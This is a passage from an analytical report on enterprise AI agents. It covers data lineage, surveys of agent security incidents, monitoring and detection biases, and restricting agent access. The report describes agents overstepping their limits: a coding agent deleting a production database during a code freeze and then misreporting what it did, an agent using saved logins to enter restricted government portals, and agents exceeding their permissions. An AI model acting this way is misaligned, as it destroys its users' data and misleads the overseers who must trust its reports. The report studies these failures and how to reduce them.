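Each needs a different repair. Replacing the model would fix only the last one, and correcting the supplier record would fix only the first. A full trace of the agent's steps provides the information for the second column. The first column requires data lineage, the record of where a value came from and how it changed. Without lineage, the company cannot tell an outdated record from an outdated copy. If it also lacks the trace, both look like a fault in the model.

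One way to record the version is to give each one its own fingerprint. Besanson calculates an identifier for a record *r* as

id(*r*) = *H*(content of *r*, metadata of *r*)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that is practically unique. Changing one digit of the account number, or only the date of the last update, produces a different code. The system logs the codes of all the records behind each action. An investigator can then look up exactly what the agent relied on, provided the company has kept the old versions.

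When a fact can change, the company needs to keep both the date it became true and the date the company recorded it. If a supplier changed banks on 1 April but a clerk did not enter the new account until 20 June, an agent that paid the old account on 3 May made a wrong payment, even though it matched the record at the time. If the company kept only the first date, the agent would appear to have ignored the new account.

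The lineage of a calculated figure has to include the query that produced it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* describes an agent that claims to have left out trial customers although its query included them. Someone who reads only the agent's explanation would look for the error in the customer table instead of the query.

Lineage shows where a value came from, but not whether it is true. The supplier record could have a complete change history and still be out of date because nobody passed on the letter.

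### Whether to repair the data first

Many data managers and vendors argue that companies should put their data in order before letting agents act on it. The stale-price experiment supports them on one point, since a model cannot make up for missing information about a record's age. Help Net Security describes one version of this approach, "shifting left", in which companies check data where it enters the business so every later user benefits. In the invoice example, this would mean updating the supplier record the day the letter arrives.

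The objection is that a company that waits for clean data may wait forever, because new errors appear while people correct old ones. It could instead give an agent a small set of records that somebody has checked. In the earlier example of 1,000 suppliers, 100 busy suppliers received 90% of the payments, and outdated accounts would have misdirected 1.9% of all payments. Confirming the accounts of those 100 suppliers removes 0.9 percentage points of this error. Confirming the other 900 removes the remaining 1.0 but takes nine times the work. If the company lets the agent pay only suppliers with confirmed accounts, 100 phone calls are enough for the agent to handle nine payments in ten, and clerks can handle the rest.

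A company can curate definitions in the same way. A semantic layer is a maintained list of what each term means and which columns hold it, so an agent does not have to guess what "open" means. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) finds that this is effective, but that the main remaining difficulty is keeping the layer's quality high. The results from the fictional company also support this approach, because the strongest agents answered most questions when somebody had written the rules down.

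Agents can also help clean the data by listing likely duplicates, inconsistent formats and contradictory records for a person to approve. They can't find out from the database alone that a supplier has changed banks. A company should test such an agent before relying on it, and *AutoDataBench* (2026) suggests how. It gives a model a deliberately corrupted dataset without identifying the faults, then judges the repairs by how useful the data have become. The garden-furniture company could put 50 errors into a copy of its supplier table, then count how many the agent finds and how many correct records it wrongly changes.

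On this evidence, a company does not need to repair all its data before deploying an agent, but it would be reckless to let an agent move money without repairing any of it. Repairs should start with the fields that determine the agent's action, which for the payment agent are the bank account and the date somebody last confirmed it. An agent that only drafts reports for a person to check can start with worse data.

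The EU's AI Act does not solve this problem for most companies. Article 10, on data governance, requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. It does not cover the input data an agent reads in daily use, such as a supplier record. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control them. Neither duty applies before December 2027, and paying invoices is not a high-risk use. The EU's data protection law is stricter in one respect, because it already requires personal data, including a self-employed supplier's bank details, to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

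## Does the lack of visibility cause harm?

The argument that poor visibility harms companies has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many agents act unobserved.
2. Unobserved agents make costly errors.
3. Observation would catch those errors in time.
4. Therefore, the lack of observation causes harm.

Many agents do act unobserved, and companies that search for unknown agents keep finding them, though the exact share is uncertain. The other two premises are harder to establish, because an agent can cause losses while someone is watching it, and even a perfect record may be read only after the money is gone.

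### Incident rates from 47% to 88%

Six surveys asked companies whether agents or other AI systems had caused security problems. Each survey's sponsor sells a remedy. Teleport (2026), for example, sells software that controls access to computer systems. TechInformed gives the definition used in the EMA survey.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives, December 2025 | An agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year, experienced or suspected | 88% |
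| Illumio, reported by Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published October 2026 | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | About 75% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | An agent security incident in the past year | 65% |
| EMA, reported by TechInformed | 202 IT and security decision-makers, published summer 2026 | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
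| Teleport | 205 infrastructure and security leaders, December 2025 | An AI-related security incident, experienced or strongly suspected | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from how the survey questions were worded. An executive who only wondered whether an agent had leaked a file could truthfully answer as part of Gravitee's 88%. In the Illumio survey, about a quarter of respondents reported each of three events: an agent connecting to a system without security approval, an agent reaching data it should not have seen, and an agent starting an action nobody had approved. Any of these could happen without causing damage. NeuralTrust reports a lower share, one in five, when the word used was "breach".

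In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported an incident, 53% said their agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their permissions, and only 8% said this never happened. Based on the other 92%, Zenity's chief executive claimed that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", but that group would also include a company where it happened once.

The Cloud Security Alliance found 65% in one survey and 47% in the other, and wording does not obviously explain the difference. With samples this large, chance would almost never produce a gap of 18 percentage points. The Token Security survey took place a few months later, when companies had probably deployed more agents, and it covered automated workflows as well as agents. The respondents may also have worked at different kinds of companies.

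The surveys also differ on consequences. Among organisations with an incident in the Token Security survey, 61% suffered data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, according to The Paypers. These are about 40%, 28% and 23% of all respondents. None reported an incident without material impact, which is odd because security teams routinely deal with minor incidents. Respondents may have counted only harmful events as incidents. In the EMA survey, fewer than half of the organisations with an incident reported measurable impact (29% of all respondents). EMA did not break the impact down by type or severity, so the 29% could include both a brief outage and a large theft.

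Collections of public incidents are better evidence that agents cause real losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed since 2022. In 92 of them, a system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures hurt a real person or organisation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) examined 72 incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker in 62. The agent had typically done what it was asked to do but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

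Agents do make harmful errors, but Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry cannot show how often, since nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The survey figures don't separate monitored agents from unmonitored ones, so they cannot show that unmonitored agents do more harm.

### Why better monitoring raises the count

Comparing incident counts across firms can make those that monitor their agents closely look worse, because they detect more of their incidents. Suppose two firms each suffer ten incidents in a year, spread evenly over their agents. If one monitors 90% of its agents and the other 30%, the first will count nine incidents and the second three.

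Monitoring could even appear harmful when it prevents harm. If it helped the first firm halve its incidents to five, that firm would still count four or five, more than the other firm's three. The counts would match only if the first firm prevented two thirds of its incidents.

Surveys usually ask only whether a company had at least one incident. If a firm suffers *k* incidents and notices each with probability *q*, the chance that it answers yes is

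1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With two incidents each, the closely watched firm answers yes 99% of the time and the poorly watched firm 51%. With ten each, the poorly watched firm answers yes 97% of the time. As companies run more agents, the share answering yes will approach 100% almost regardless of how well the agents are monitored.

A company can also notice an incident without knowing that an agent was involved. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, reports that only 26% of organisations were very confident they could prove an agent's part in a security or fraud incident. The rest may attribute some of their agents' mistakes to employees.

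Teleport reports that 72% of organisations confident in their AI deployments had an incident, compared with 33% of the others. The company treats this as a warning about overconfidence, but the result is hard to interpret because confident firms may also use AI for more work, or examine it more closely and find more incidents.

### Comparing losses instead of incidents

A firm is less likely to overlook a large loss than a small incident, so studies of losses avoid part of this problem. The best known is IBM's yearly study of data breaches. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* reports that in the 2025 edition, high levels of shadow AI added $670,000 to the cost of the average breach. This is close to the comparison needed, because shadow AI is by definition AI that the company does not oversee.

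Differences in detection can also distort comparisons of average breach costs. Suppose two firms each suffer nine breaches costing $100,000 and one costing $2 million. A firm that detects all ten will report an average of $290,000, while one that notices only the largest will report $2 million. Both lost the same amount, but breaches appear about seven times as expensive at the firm with poor detection. Firms with a lot of shadow AI may also differ in other ways, such as having looser security in general.

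IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes the newer edition, which covers 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. In the study as a whole, 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, the rate of attacks on AI works out as follows:

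- without controls: 0.20 × 0.92 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 31%
- with controls: 0.20 × 0.08 ÷ 0.40 = 4%

The difference is large, but hindsight probably exaggerates it. Breach investigators will find missing controls, while a company whose AI nobody attacked may never check whether its own controls work. IBM's category covers only attacks, so it leaves out agents that delete something by mistake. Access controls also limit what can be reached without showing anyone what an agent does, so the result is little evidence about visibility.

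Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 68% of the organisations had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63% a year earlier. It does not compare their losses with those of the other 32%.

Boston Consulting Group's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) compares outcomes at companies with different numbers of AI security controls. Among security chiefs whose companies had at least seven controls in use, 18% to 29% reported significant impact from each of three AI-related threats, compared with 30% to 46% at companies with three or fewer. "Significant impact" is a good measure here because a company can notice that it lost money without monitoring its agents. But the groups had only 18 and 26 members, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The list of controls also mixes agent monitoring and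 logging with guardrails and the replacement of old passwords and keys, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

### What the records would have changed

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, during a code freeze. The agent then misreported what it had done, as Wang and colleagues note. An independent log would have helped the investigation, but it would probably not have saved the data, because the agent's user was already working with it and had told it many times to change nothing without permission.

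A missing record can also get an agent blamed for something it did not do. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server that wiped a Swedish broadcaster's finished season. According to Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the loss to human error. A survey of suspected incidents would still have included it. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they collected, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model.

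The reverse mistake, attributing an agent's actions to a person, is likely when the agent uses that person's login. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating how an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals. Wang and colleagues recreated the situation offline and tested five current models. In 14 of 15 sessions, the agent entered the restricted area using the sign-in saved in the browser. A portal that logs only the account would record such a visit as the account owner's.

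Evidence that poor records slow people down is broader for everyday faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) analysed 13,602 documented faults in 40 agent systems and concluded that weak error handling and limited logging turn simple programming mistakes into faults that are hard to diagnose. Engineers lose time as a result, even if no customer notices.

None of these cases shows how many hours or euros a better record would have saved, because public accounts of incidents seldom describe the safeguards well enough. Kumar and colleagues left the performance of controls out of their statistics for this reason.

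Agents sometimes cause harm even when it is clear afterwards what they did. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. Nobody had to work out what had happened or which agent was responsible.

### Harm that takes nine seconds and harm that takes months

Few companies could have responded to that deletion in time. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58% of organisations in the Zenity survey took five hours or longer to detect and respond to incidents. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that seven of the 202 organisations in the EMA survey usually first learned of an agent's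 out-of-scope actions from a customer or partner. Similarly, in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

More alerts do not necessarily help. BetaNews' *90 percent of organizations face attacks involving lateral movement* covers a survey of security teams that receive over 2,000 alerts a day. In the survey, 92% of organisations had suffered incidents because somebody missed an alert or did not investigate it. The survey was not about agents, but alerts from agents would go into the same queue.

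Observation is more useful when harm continues or repeats. The breached organisations in IBM's study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to Security Management, and a leak that lasts that long leaves plenty of time to intervene. If the garden-furniture company's payment agent sends 18,400 euros to an outdated account every month, it misdirects 220,800 euros in a year, but someone who notices after the first payment can stop the other eleven.

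Observation would therefore catch only some errors in time to prevent harm. Poor visibility probably does little to cause a sudden deletion, but it can let a small recurring error grow into a large one.

### The case for restricting access instead

If monitoring often comes too late, a company might do better to limit what its agents can access. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, even if nobody is monitoring the agent.

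Teleport's survey has the most quoted figures for this view. Organisations that gave AI systems too much access had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that granted only the access needed for the task. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, the overall rate of 59% implies that about 71% had given too much access:

0.71 × 76% + 0.29 × 17% ≈ 59%

That leaves about 60 organisations in the smaller group, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Better detection doesn't explain the result either, because companies that restrict access carefully probably also monitor more carefully, which should make them count more incidents.

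Other explanations are possible. A security chief whose agent has just caused an incident is more likely to decide that it had too much access. Companies that give AI wide access may also use it for riskier work. The data-security vendor Netwrix found a similar pattern, with breaches at 43% of organisations where AI had greatly increased the number of identities needing access and at 11% of those where it had not changed access much. Digital IT News' *Netwrix Data and Identity Report Reveals Gaps in AI Security Readiness* adds that the gap persisted among organisations with good visibility into their data. The figures cover breaches of any kind, so agents did not necessarily cause them, but they suggest that better visibility does not remove the risk of wider access.

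Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they ran experiments. They built 108 offline copies of reported incidents, each with a control version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. For each model, they estimated

τ = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without it)

In the copy of the Replit incident, the project's tests used the production database, while the control used a temporary one. Current models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with this hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the copied incidents, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Software checked each system's final state, so the count did not depend on anyone noticing the harm.

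In the same experiments, the models caused no harm when a user had to confirm the agent's action, though a real approver with 300 requests a day would do worse. Specific warnings also worked well. Harm fell to 2% of sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when a warning after each tool result named the hazard and its consequence. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left harm at 83% to 98%. Someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and past records are an obvious place to learn about it.

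Restricting access also has limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent might do there. The payment agent needs access to the bank. Even if the company restricts it to confirmed accounts and to sums below 20,000 euros, it could still pay a confirmed supplier 18,400 euros instead of 1,840. To catch that error, a person or program has to compare the payment with the invoice.

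Companies also find it hard to decide what to allow. When Illumio asked respondents for their two main AI controls, a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president, told Zorz that companies don't want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". A log makes it easier to decide which permissions to remove. If the payment agent has used three of its twelve tools in a month, the company can withdraw most of the other nine at little risk.

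The Paypers reports that only 11% of organisations in the Token Security survey automatically block actions that exceed an agent's scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require logging.

### Restricting agents that nobody has listed

The Cloud Security Alliance replies that restrictions depend on visibility. A company cannot set limits for an agent it does not know about, or decide when that agent needs human approval. Unknown agents may also inherit access from existing tools and service accounts that nobody designed for agents.

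The reply holds for limits tailored to a particular agent, but a company can also limit unknown agents by restricting the systems they could reach. If the clerk who built the reading agent has no authority to order transfers, an agent that uses the clerk's login can't order them either. Moving the production database out of reach of the development tools would protect it from every coding agent on the development machines, including those the security team has never found.

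However, such a limit applies equally to the agent and the person whose login it uses. The clerk may have good reason to open every supplier's file now and then, while the reading agent needs only the invoices that arrived that morning. To give the agent less access than the clerk, the company has to know that the agent exists and issue it a separate identity.

Restrictions also go out of date if nobody compares them with what agents do. According to Cequence, 14% of organisations in the EMA survey let agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP without restriction. Most of the others used an approved list, but only 49% of those with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. At the other organisations with a list, a tool approved for an experiment may still be available to every agent months later.
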